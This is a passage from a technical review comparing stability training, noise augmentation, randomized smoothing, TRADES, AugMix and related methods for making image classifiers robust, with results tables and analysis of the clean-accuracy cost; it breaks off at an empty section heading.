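| CIFAR-100, clean | 75.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 30.6% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 59.1% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, noisy | 24.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |

Stability training avoided more than half of the clean accuracy loss on all three datasets. Its stability weight was only 0.2 or 0.3, so its slope penalty was much weaker than that of noise augmentation. A weaker penalty could explain the higher clean accuracy, but on its own it should have lowered accuracy on noisy images, which was also higher. Stability training used clean images in every training step, while the augmented networks trained only on noisy copies, and this difference may have improved both scores. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis kept the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy on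 the test set, which slightly inflates the clean scores in every column.

Stability training in this form also helped with distortions other than noise. On the CIFAR versions of ImageNet-C, it raised average accuracy by 9 to 12 points with two larger networks. About half of that gain came from noise, and the gain on blur, weather and digital corruptions works out at roughly 5 or 6 points. This contradicts the failed ImageNet-C test, but Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned that results on 32-by-32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

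*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) reports a more practical test, in which MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, was fine-tuned on photographs from a Samsung phone. Instability, the share of nearly identical Samsung and iPhone photographs that the network classified differently, was 6.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 4.8% with Gaussian noise and the KL stability loss, and 4.5% when simulated changes in colour, contrast and compression replaced the noise. Accuracy rose slightly. The best stability weight for Gaussian noise was 1, ten times the highest value in the ImageNet-C test. The experiments did not test noise augmentation with labels.

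Eilertsen, Mantiuk and Unger (2019), in *Single-frame Regularization for Temporally Stable CNNs*, worked on networks that produce images instead of classes, one to colour grey photographs and another to restore detail in overexposed areas. The stability loss reduced flicker in video and improved the images, but perturbing the inputs with Gaussian noise worked visibly less well than using small shifts, rotations and zooms. Plain augmentation with those movements helped much less than matching outputs. Combining the matching loss with the ordinary loss on the moved copies mostly made results worse, "possibly due to underfitting". Zheng and colleagues suspected the same problem in a different task, but neither group reports a training loss to confirm it.

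### Why the results conflict

| | Hendrycks and Dietterich | Laermann and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
| Training distortion | Uniform noise, up to 0.1 | Gaussian noise, 0.01 to 1.0; also other distortions | Gaussian noise of about 0.08, alone or with four other distortions |
| Stability weight | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 10 | Not stated |
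| Length of fine-tuning | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 30 epochs |
| Comparison with augmentation | None | Distortion on all or half of the images | One or several distortions |
| Test distortions | The 15 in ImageNet-C | Noise, JPEG, resizing, worst-case noise, rotation and crops | The training distortions |

The studies conflict most directly on whether stability training improves accuracy on noisy images. It did in every study that reports this measure except Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C test. The most likely reason is that the training in that test was weaker. At the settings of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, the slope penalty matches that of noise augmentation at noise levels between 0.05 and 0.15, while in the ImageNet-C test the matching level is at most 0.018. Hendrycks and Dietterich would have needed to repeat their test with stronger noise or larger weights to rule out this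 explanation.

Noise strength doesn't explain the conflict with the original paper. The ImageNet setting that Zheng and colleagues single out has an equivalent noise level of about 0.004, well inside the range of the failed test, yet it improved accuracy on compressed images. The choice of test images may matter more. JPEG compression is one of the 15 corruptions averaged in the mCE, so a network could improve on JPEG while its mCE got worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not report their JPEG result separately.

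Differences in test images also explain some of the disagreement about general robustness. Laermann and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise generalizes well, but only to noise-like distortions, and they did not test blur, fog or changes in brightness. Kapoor and colleagues found that it transfers to other noise but not to their remaining distortions, which included blur and brightness. These two findings are compatible, but the gains that Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis found on blur and weather are harder to reconcile with them. Image size, network design and training from scratch could all contribute to the difference.

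The shape of the noise distribution probably matters little. For faint noise, the slope penalty depends only on the variance, so uniform and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation should have almost the same effect. None of the three studies compared the two directly.

The starting networks differed in a way that could affect clean accuracy. Laermann and colleagues avoided pretrained weights because these already reflect data augmentation, and they describe no random crops or mirror images in training their baseline. With 450 images per class, such a network probably overfits, so extra regularization can help it more. By contrast, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were both trained on the full ImageNet training set.

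None of these studies isolated the effect of which layers are trained. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layers, while Laermann and colleagues continued training the same way as for their baseline, apparently updating every layer.

The three studies also lack a copy of the starting network fine-tuned for the same time on clean images alone. Eilertsen and colleagues included this control in their larger experiments, and it changed the apparent effect of the matching loss, which matched outputs under small movements. Their network for overexposed photographs scored 25.5 decibels for image quality (higher is better) before fine-tuning and 25.4 after fine-tuning with the matching loss. The copy fine-tuned without that loss reached 26.0, so the loss lowered quality by more than half a decibel rather than the 0.1 suggested by the before-and-after scores. For the colouring network,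 the control made the matching loss look better, because ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 18.6 to 18.4 while fine-tuning with the matching loss raised it to 18.9.

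## Heavy noise, worst-case perturbations and the cost in clean accuracy

Most of the studies above gave the stability loss a weight of 1 or less, but research on adversarial attacks often uses much larger weights. An attacker searches for the small change to an image that is most likely to make the network wrong, rather than adding random noise. Researchers have trained networks to withstand such changes using weights of 6 or more and noise heavy enough to hide much of the picture. These networks become more robust but lose more accuracy on unmodified images.

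### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers come with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise at noise level $\sigma$ to each.
2. Classify every copy with the same network.
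3. Return the class that wins the most votes.
4. Use the vote shares to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter the answer.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve to its left. The radius limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

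Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the network calls 90% of the noisy copies "fox" and 10% "dog". The values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. An attacker could shift 100 pixel values by almost 0.032 each, about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the answer would still be "fox". If the network called 99% of the copies "fox", the radius would be 0.58.

The proof starts from the fact that changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues asked which network would lose the most votes for "fox" after such a move, given that it starts with 90%. The answer is a network whose boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the move. After a move of length $r$, even this network still gives "fox" a share of

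$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 0.2 leaves at least 68% of the votes, and this minimum falls to 50% at 0.32. The argument holds for any network design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees for security, still calls this type of certificate the best-performing one for smoothing.

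In practice, a program has to estimate the probabilities by counting votes, so it uses a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$. Jeong and Shin counted 100,000 votes per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, even a unanimous vote guarantees a radius of only about 3.8 times $\sigma$.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least that radius. At radius zero it is the accuracy on unmodified test images, which most papers call clean accuracy. "Smoothed accuracy" is a clearer name, because a smoothed classifier adds noise to every image before classifying it, so the figure measures how well the network recognizes noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured a smoothed accuracy of 67% at a noise level of 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. A network could fit the clean task perfectly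 and still show such a decline, because heavy noise hides what the picture shows.

### Stability training for smoothed classifiers

A smoothed classifier needs a network that gives the same answer for most noisy copies of an image. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise augmentation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) had already tried stability training for this purpose in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, using the cross-entropy form of the loss. Li and Wang's formula guarantees a smaller radius, which would be about 0.26 instead of 0.32 in the fox example.

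On CIFAR-10, their method certified 65.6% of test images at a radius of 0.14 and classified 80.5% of unmodified images correctly. The best earlier method in their comparison, which combined several networks trained for provable robustness, certified 58.7% and classified 68.8% correctly. The two methods differ in more than stability training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Li and colleagues also plotted results without stability training and called the improvement significant, but they gave no numbers. They described the comparison network once as having no stability training and once as having Gaussian augmentation, so it is unclear whether it was trained on noise. They also didn't state the stability weight.

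Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in an appendix to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.25, once with noise augmentation and once with the KL form of the stability loss at a weight of 6, keeping the other settings the same. Stability training lowered smoothed accuracy by roughly 3 points and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 13 points. On a wider network, noise augmentation did better at radii below 0.25 and stability training at larger radii. The paper plots these results and gives only rounded differences.

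The formula for the radius helps explain the pattern. At a noise level of 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires the correct class to win about 97.7% of the votes. The stability loss rewards agreement between the clean and noisy outputs, so it can turn a clear majority into a nearly unanimous one. Noise augmentation instead rewards the correct label on each noisy copy, which is closer to what smoothed accuracy measures.

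The large weight probably matters as well. Carmon and colleagues found a loss of accuracy at a weight of 6, whereas Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis found an advantage at 0.2 and 0.3. This fits the idea that the strength of the penalty matters more than whether the noisy image has a label, although the two studies measured accuracy differently. Carmon and colleagues didn't report how their networks performed on clean images without smoothing, so the 3-point loss is only weak evidence about whether the networks underfitted the clean task.

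### Collapse at large weights

Jeong and Shin tested stability training on the same ResNet-110 design and got much worse results. They also tested their own method, which adds their consistency loss between noisy outputs to ordinary noise augmentation. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, using the best stability weight they found at each noise level:

| Noise level | Training | Smoothed accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
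|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise augmentation | 76.6% | 42.2% |
| 0.25 | Stability training, weight 2 | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| 0.25 | Noise augmentation plus consistency, weight 20 | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| 1.0 | Noise augmentation | 47.2% | 34.0% |
| 1.0 | Stability training, weight 1 | 43.5% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | Noise augmentation plus consistency, weight 10 | 47.1% | 38.1% |

At a noise level of 0.25, stability training lowered smoothed accuracy by 4.3 points and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 1.1 points. At weights of 5, 10 and 20, smoothed accuracy fell to about 10% (chance level), and the average certified radius matched that of a network that gives every image the same answer.

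The network that Carmon and colleagues trained at a weight of 6 did not collapse, and the form of the loss is a likely reason. Jeong and Shin used the cross-entropy form, which rewards confident answers even when they are wrong, while Carmon and colleagues used the KL form. The training schedules also differed, and neither group compared the two forms of the stability loss.

Jeong and Shin added a consistency loss to training that used true labels on every noisy copy. At a noise level of 0.25, this loss raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 15.4 points and lowered smoothed accuracy by only 0.7 points. Matching outputs was therefore useful even when the noisy images kept their labels.

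Jeong and Shin suggest that stability training does worse because it trains the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images. A smoothed classifier runs the network only on noisy images, so learning to classify clean ones may use capacity without improving its predictions.

The consistency loss also lowers smoothed accuracy when its weight is large enough. On MNIST at a noise level of 1.0, smoothed accuracy was 96.4% without the loss, 92.5% at a weight of 20 and 81.6% at a weight of 35. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 rose from 10.8% without the loss to 26.8% and 31.4% at those weights. On ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5, a weight of 10 lowered smoothed accuracy from 57% to 54% and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 29% to 37%, measured on 500 images.

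Later work still treats training for noise as a problem to solve. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes Jeong and Shin's loss as one of the established remedies for networks that classify noisy images poorly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid noise-augmented training in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, partly because it can reduce clean accuracy. They replace the thousands of noisy copies used in standard smoothing with a calculation on the network's output probabilities, and achieve stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

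### Worst-case perturbations in TRADES

TRADES is a training method that replaces the random noise in the stability loss with the most damaging change it can find. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. With $p(x)$ as the output for image $x$ and $\beta$ as the stability weight, the loss is

$$L = H(y, p(x)) + \beta \max_{x'} D\bigl(p(x), p(x')\bigr)$$

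The maximum covers all images $x'$ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a set limit. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.031, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the program approximates it. It first adds a tiny amount of random noise, because at the clean image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. It then changes every pixel by 0.007 in whichever direction increases the difference between the outputs, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After ten such steps, it updates the network's weights using the altered image. This training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

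Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with the 2016 form of stability training on a large Wide ResNet. They tested both against an attack that also searches step by step:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training with true labels | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
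| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Stability training preserved clean accuracy well but offered almost no protection against worst-case perturbations. This makes sense if the network's scores are locally linear in the pixels, because the effects of random noise then partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose shifts that all move a score in the same direction. The attacker's effect can be up to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as large as the typical effect of noise with the same shift per pixel.

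Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by adding noise at test time and guaranteeing predictions only within a short radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at a level of 0.25 has a total length of about 14, while the radii in the examples above are below 0.6. Li and colleagues found that their networks became vulnerable without the test-time noise. With it, their method did slightly worse than TRADES against small attacks and better against large ones. NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2019, although one reviewer still had concerns about this comparison, according to the published meta-review.

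Against worst-case perturbations, matching the clean output did slightly better than using the true label. At a weight of 1, TRADES beat adversarial training with true labels by 1.3 points on clean images and 2.1 points under attack. But TRADES also trained on clean images, while the other method did not, so this comparison has the same weakness as many of the random-noise comparisons.

The weight sets how much clean accuracy the network gives up. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-18:

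| Weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a much easier task, clean accuracy fell by just 0.25 points over the same range of weights.

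### Adding unlabelled images

Part of this cost comes from a shortage of training images. Carmon and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which reached 96.0% accuracy. They then used it to label 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was taken. Finally, they trained a new network with the TRADES loss on both sets. They did the same with stability training and smoothing, and ran a similar experiment on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that comes with 531,000 extra images:

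| Training | Clean or smoothed accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training with unlabelled images | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, TRADES with unlabelled images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, TRADES with the same images and true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

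The attacks differ in strength, so only rows with the same dataset and method can be compared. For stability training, the last column gives guaranteed accuracy when every pixel can change by up to 2 steps out of 255.

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the extra images raised clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. They raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from reducing the clean accuracy lost to robust training. On SVHN, true labels for the extra images added less than half a point, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

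The training curves also look more like overfitting than underfitting. Without the extra images, test accuracy under attack peaked and then declined, while clean accuracy kept rising slowly. Stopping training at the peak gave 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 54.1% under attack, close to the published TRADES network's results. With the extra images, accuracy under attack did not decline.

Carmon and colleagues explain the need for more data with a simple model in which two classes form overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. If $n_0$ labelled examples are enough to learn a moderately accurate classifier, about $4\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many are enough for high accuracy when an attacker can shift each coordinate by $\epsilon$. Other researchers had proved that no method can achieve this robustness with far fewer labelled examples alone. Small errors in what the classifier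 has learned mostly cancel out on ordinary examples, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. Carmon and colleagues proved that $n_0$ labels are sufficient even against this attacker if the classifier also learns from enough unlabelled examples.

Matching outputs on the extra images without first labelling them helped much less. When Carmon and colleagues did this with the TRADES penalty, clean accuracy was 83.2% and accuracy under attack was 56.5%. The ordinary network's labels therefore seem to matter, perhaps because that network is more accurate on clean images. Raghunathan and colleagues use an ordinary network's output in the loss itself, as a fixed target for both the clean and the altered version of each unlabelled image.

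A shortage of images explains less of the accuracy lost in stability training. Carmon and colleagues saw no overfitting with stability training, and the extra images raised smoothed accuracy by only 2.8 points. It remained more than 15 points below the ordinary network's accuracy on images without noise. Training for up to four times as long did not help, nor did two stronger forms of data augmentation. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the noise that smoothing adds to every test image.

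### Network capacity

Larger networks also lose less clean accuracy, as we would expect if underfitting is part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the much larger Wide ResNet with the same perturbation limit, number of steps and length of training. At a weight of 1, the larger network scored 1.6 points higher on clean images and 4.5 points higher under attack. At a weight of 6, it scored 3.2 points higher on clean images than ResNet-18 did at a weight of 5. With ordinary training, such networks differ by only about one point, judging by the results of Zhang's group and of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, so the larger network seems to help more when the weight is high.

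Jeong and Shin found a similar pattern with smoothing. At a noise level of 0.5, adding their consistency loss at a weight of 20 lowered smoothed accuracy by 10.3 points in ResNet-20 and by 6.7 points in the much deeper ResNet-110. With noise augmentation alone, ResNet-20 was 1.3 points more accurate than ResNet-110. Capacity therefore seems to have mattered mainly when the consistency loss was strong, although these results come from single training runs. Jeong and Shin also cite earlier work in which robustness to attacks on ImageNet was still improving at 638 layers.

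These results make some underfitting likely at large weights. However, larger networks can also generalize better to new images, and none of these comparisons includes the clean training loss.

### Unavoidable trade-offs

For some tasks, resisting attacks means losing clean accuracy, even with more data or a larger network. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single input between 0 and 1, where the correct class alternates from one interval of length $\epsilon$ to the next. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move the input by $\epsilon$ can always push it into a neighbouring interval, so the error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier can do better under attack.

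*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes a less artificial case in which accuracy depends on many weak features. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single feature identifies the class 51% of the time, but the average of all of them does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other class reverses the averages and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore these features. If the only other feature is right 95% of the time, the classifier's clean accuracy cannot exceed 95%, even with unlimited data.

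Photographs may contain many weak clues of this kind, but they don't resemble the first example. Changing each pixel by 8 steps out of 255 rarely changes what a person sees, so high accuracy under such attacks should be possible in principle. The gains from unlabelled images show that at least part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 was avoidable. Even with the extra images, the TRADES network was almost 7 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network trained on the same data. The first 100,000 of the 500,000 images produced about half of the gain, so closing the rest of the gap with data alone could take many more.

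## Matching predictions across varied corruptions

Later methods go beyond noise and match predictions across rotations, colour changes, blur and damaged image files. Some match quantities inside the network instead of its final probabilities. Most keep or improve accuracy on clean images, but they also train on a wider range of images, which can raise accuracy even without a matching loss. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a comparison network trained on the same altered images with their true labels and no matching loss.

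### Mixed chains of image operations

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a method that many later papers use as a baseline. For each training image, AugMix makes two altered copies. Each copy takes three steps:

1. Apply between one and three random operations in a row, such as a rotation, a shift, a shear or posterizing, which reduces the number of colour levels. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
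2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original in a random proportion. With the default settings every proportion is equally likely, so on average half of the final image comes from the original.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognizable, but the mixing keeps the copy close enough to the original for the same label to apply. The operations exclude noise, blur and direct changes to brightness or contrast, so ImageNet-C still tests the network on distortions it was not trained on.

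The network classifies the original and both copies. If $p_0$ is its output for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its outputs for the copies, and $m$ is the average of all three, the loss is

$$L = H(y, p_0) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, m)\bigr)$$

As in stability training, the label applies only to the clean image. The second term is $\lambda$ times the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the three outputs alike and so pulls the clean prediction towards their average too. Unlike the KL divergence, which has no upper limit, the JS divergence can't exceed $\ln 3$ (about 1.10), which stops a few badly distorted images from dominating training.

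Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis give the weight in the original AugMix program as 12. This is much larger than the weights in most stability training, but it multiplies the JS divergence, which is smaller than the KL divergence for the same outputs. If both copies change the logits slightly and independently, a Taylor expansion puts the average JS divergence at 4/9 of the KL divergence between the clean output and one copy. The fraction is 2/9 if both copies change the logits in the same way. A weight of 12 therefore corresponds to a stability weight between 2.7 and 5.3, about ten times the weights at which Gaussian noise lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

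Yet AugMix usually raises clean accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4% and its mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. On CIFAR-10, the average clean error of four networks fell from 5.4% to 5.1%, although one got slightly worse. So a large weight alone doesn't necessarily reduce clean accuracy. The kind of distortion matters too, and AugMix's copies keep much of the original picture and its fine detail.

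The improvement on ImageNet varies between papers. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists ResNet-50's clean accuracy as 75.7% without AugMix and 76.2% with it, a gain of only half a point.

### What the Jensen–Shannon loss adds

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on a Wide-ResNet. The table shows its average error on the CIFAR versions of ImageNet-C:

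| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with JS loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with JS loss (full AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The altered images alone account for 88% of the full improvement on CIFAR-10-C and 78% on CIFAR-100-C. Adding the JS matching loss to mixed chains lowered the error by a further 1.9 and 3.9 points, respectively. The loss helped in all four comparisons.

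Even these smaller gains may not come entirely from matching. Deleting the JS term from the AugMix loss leaves only ordinary training on clean images, which has an error of 26.9%. The networks without the JS loss must therefore have trained on altered images with true labels. Full AugMix includes the clean image at every step and applies the label only to that image, so the two versions differ in more than the matching term.

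Hendrycks and colleagues report only corrupted error for these variants, so the ablation doesn't show whether the JS loss raises or lowers clean accuracy. Their ImageNet results give a rough indication. AutoAugment, which searches for a good set of image operations and trains with ordinary labels, had a clean error of 22.8% after the same 180 epochs, 0.4 points higher than AugMix. So most of the improvement on clean images was possible without a matching loss.

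Richer images can also matter more than matching for robustness. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, kept AugMix's mixing but replaced its operations with random filters, smooth random warping and random colour changes. To save computation, they left out the JS loss on ImageNet:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| AugMix, with JS loss | 77.5% | 65.3 |
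| PRIME, without JS loss | 77.0% | 57.5 |

PRIME made the network much more robust than AugMix did, and still raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points over ordinary training. Modas and colleagues did use the JS loss on smaller datasets, where clean accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.4% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 95.0% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.0% to 85.9% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They didn't train these networks without the loss, so either the corrupted images or the matching could have caused the declines.

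### The same images with and without matching

Botev, Bauer and De (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*. They first trained with several altered copies of each image in the same batch, applying the true label to every copy. They then trained again with an added loss term, the average KL divergence between the outputs for every pair of copies. The images and labels stayed the same, so any change in accuracy comes from this matching loss.

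| Clean accuracy | One copy | Several copies | Several copies with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

Matching predictions added 0.6 to 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100 the gain was several times the variation between five repeated runs, while the ImageNet figures come from single runs. Botev and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and training length for each number of copies, so the gain from extra copies is less likely to come from longer training.

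The alterations were mild. Training used only random crops and mirror images for the first two networks, and added a standard set of stronger random operations for NFNet-F0. A cropped photograph is still a clean photograph, so training on it with the true label doesn't conflict with learning to classify clean images. The experiment shows that a matching loss can raise clean accuracy even when every altered image keeps its label, but with such mild alterations it can't show how a network would respond to strong noise.

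Botev and colleagues also tried a loss that averages the logits of all the copies and compares only the average with the label. Networks trained with this loss reached 64.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and adding the matching loss raised that to 75.9%. When only the average is compared with the label, confident correct predictions on a few copies can offset errors on the rest, so the loss does little to make the network classify each copy correctly. Comparing every copy with the label already pushes the outputs towards agreement, which probably explains why matching adds less than a percentage point in that case.

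Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, give a theoretical reason why matching predictions could help more than training on labelled altered copies. They prove that, for linear regression, a consistency loss uses the training data more efficiently, even with some augmentations that change the correct label. Roughly, strict matching rules out all weights whose output changes under the augmentation, which leaves fewer options to choose between using the labels. Extra labelled copies don't impose this requirement directly, and they repeat any error in the original label. The consistency loss also gave better results with a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 when everything else was kept the same.

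This argument concerns learning from limited data. If it is right, matching should improve accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting, whereas Zheng and colleagues proposed matching to avoid underfitting. The gains Botev and colleagues measured fit this explanation at least as well as one based on underfitting.

### Gaussian noise of several strengths

Diverse Gaussian Noise (DiGN), which Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis released in 2021 and revised in 2023, is a form of stability training that draws a new noise level for each noisy copy. It can also make several noisy copies of each clean image and average their KL divergences. On CIFAR-10 with a weight of 0.2, using three copies instead of one raised clean accuracy from 93.3% to 93.6% and accuracy on noisy images from 90.2% to 91.0%.

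Their analysis asks how far a small distortion $\delta$ can change the loss $\ell$ on an image. To second order,

$$|\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x)| \lesssim \|\delta\|\, \|g\| + \frac{1}{2} h\, \|\delta\|^2$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels and $h$ is its largest curvature in any direction. The slope penalty reduces both for images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently.

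Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also derive an upper limit on the probability that Gaussian noise changes the prediction by more than a given amount. This limit is too loose to be useful. It contains the factor $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR image), so it falls below 100% only for changes more than 7,000 times as large as the slope $g$ would typically produce.

Their tests of different settings are more informative about clean accuracy. By the faint-noise formula, raising the maximum noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 strengthens the slope penalty 2.25 times, and raising the weight from 0.02 to 0.05 strengthens it 2.5 times. The two changes should therefore have similar effects, but they did not:

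| Weight and maximum noise level | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.2 | 93.3% | 87.5% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.05 and 0.2 | 93.5% | 89.1% | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.02 and 0.3 | 92.9% | 87.2% | 73.3% | 62.0% |

The larger weight improved accuracy on noisy images without lowering clean accuracy. The stronger noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and did not improve accuracy on noisy images. Strong noise thus does harm that the slope penalty doesn't account for. A likely reason is the loss of fine detail that Lopes and colleagues described.

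The loss of clean accuracy also depended on the network's width. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 lost 3.0 points with DiGN, while a version with layers five times as wide scored 75.3% with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost 0.7 points and the wide one lost 0.2. These results are consistent with the smaller network lacking the capacity to learn both tasks, but there are no training losses to confirm this. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the wide network's accuracy with ordinary training varied by about half a point between runs.

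DiGN can also be combined with AugMix. With both matching losses, the wide network reached 95.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 77.6% on clean CIFAR-100 images, slightly above the 95.5% and 77.0% it reached with AugMix alone. In DenseNet-121, adding DiGN to AugMix lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. In both networks, the combination gave the best accuracy across all types of corruption.

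Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis did not train DiGN at a fixed noise level, so the only comparison with a single noise level is indirect. Random self-ensemble, an earlier method, trains with true labels on noise at one level, here 0.1, and averages its predictions over ten noisy copies of each test image. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.4% on clean images and 85.2% on noisy ones, 1.2 and 4.7 points below the network trained with true labels on varied noise levels. Varying the noise probably helped, but random self-ensemble also adds noise to clean test images, which could lower its score.

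Replacing the KL divergence with the JS divergence lowered accuracy on noisy images by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Clean accuracy fell in three of four cases and rose slightly in the other. The JS form gives a weaker penalty at the same weight, and the researchers don't say whether they adjusted the weight, so the comparison may understate how well the JS form can work.

Accuracy improved far less on larger images than on CIFAR. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with images 224 pixels wide, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis added noise to only 20% of the pixels to keep accuracy high. Average accuracy across all corruptions rose from 42.8% to 43.7%.

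### Noise, blur and damaged files

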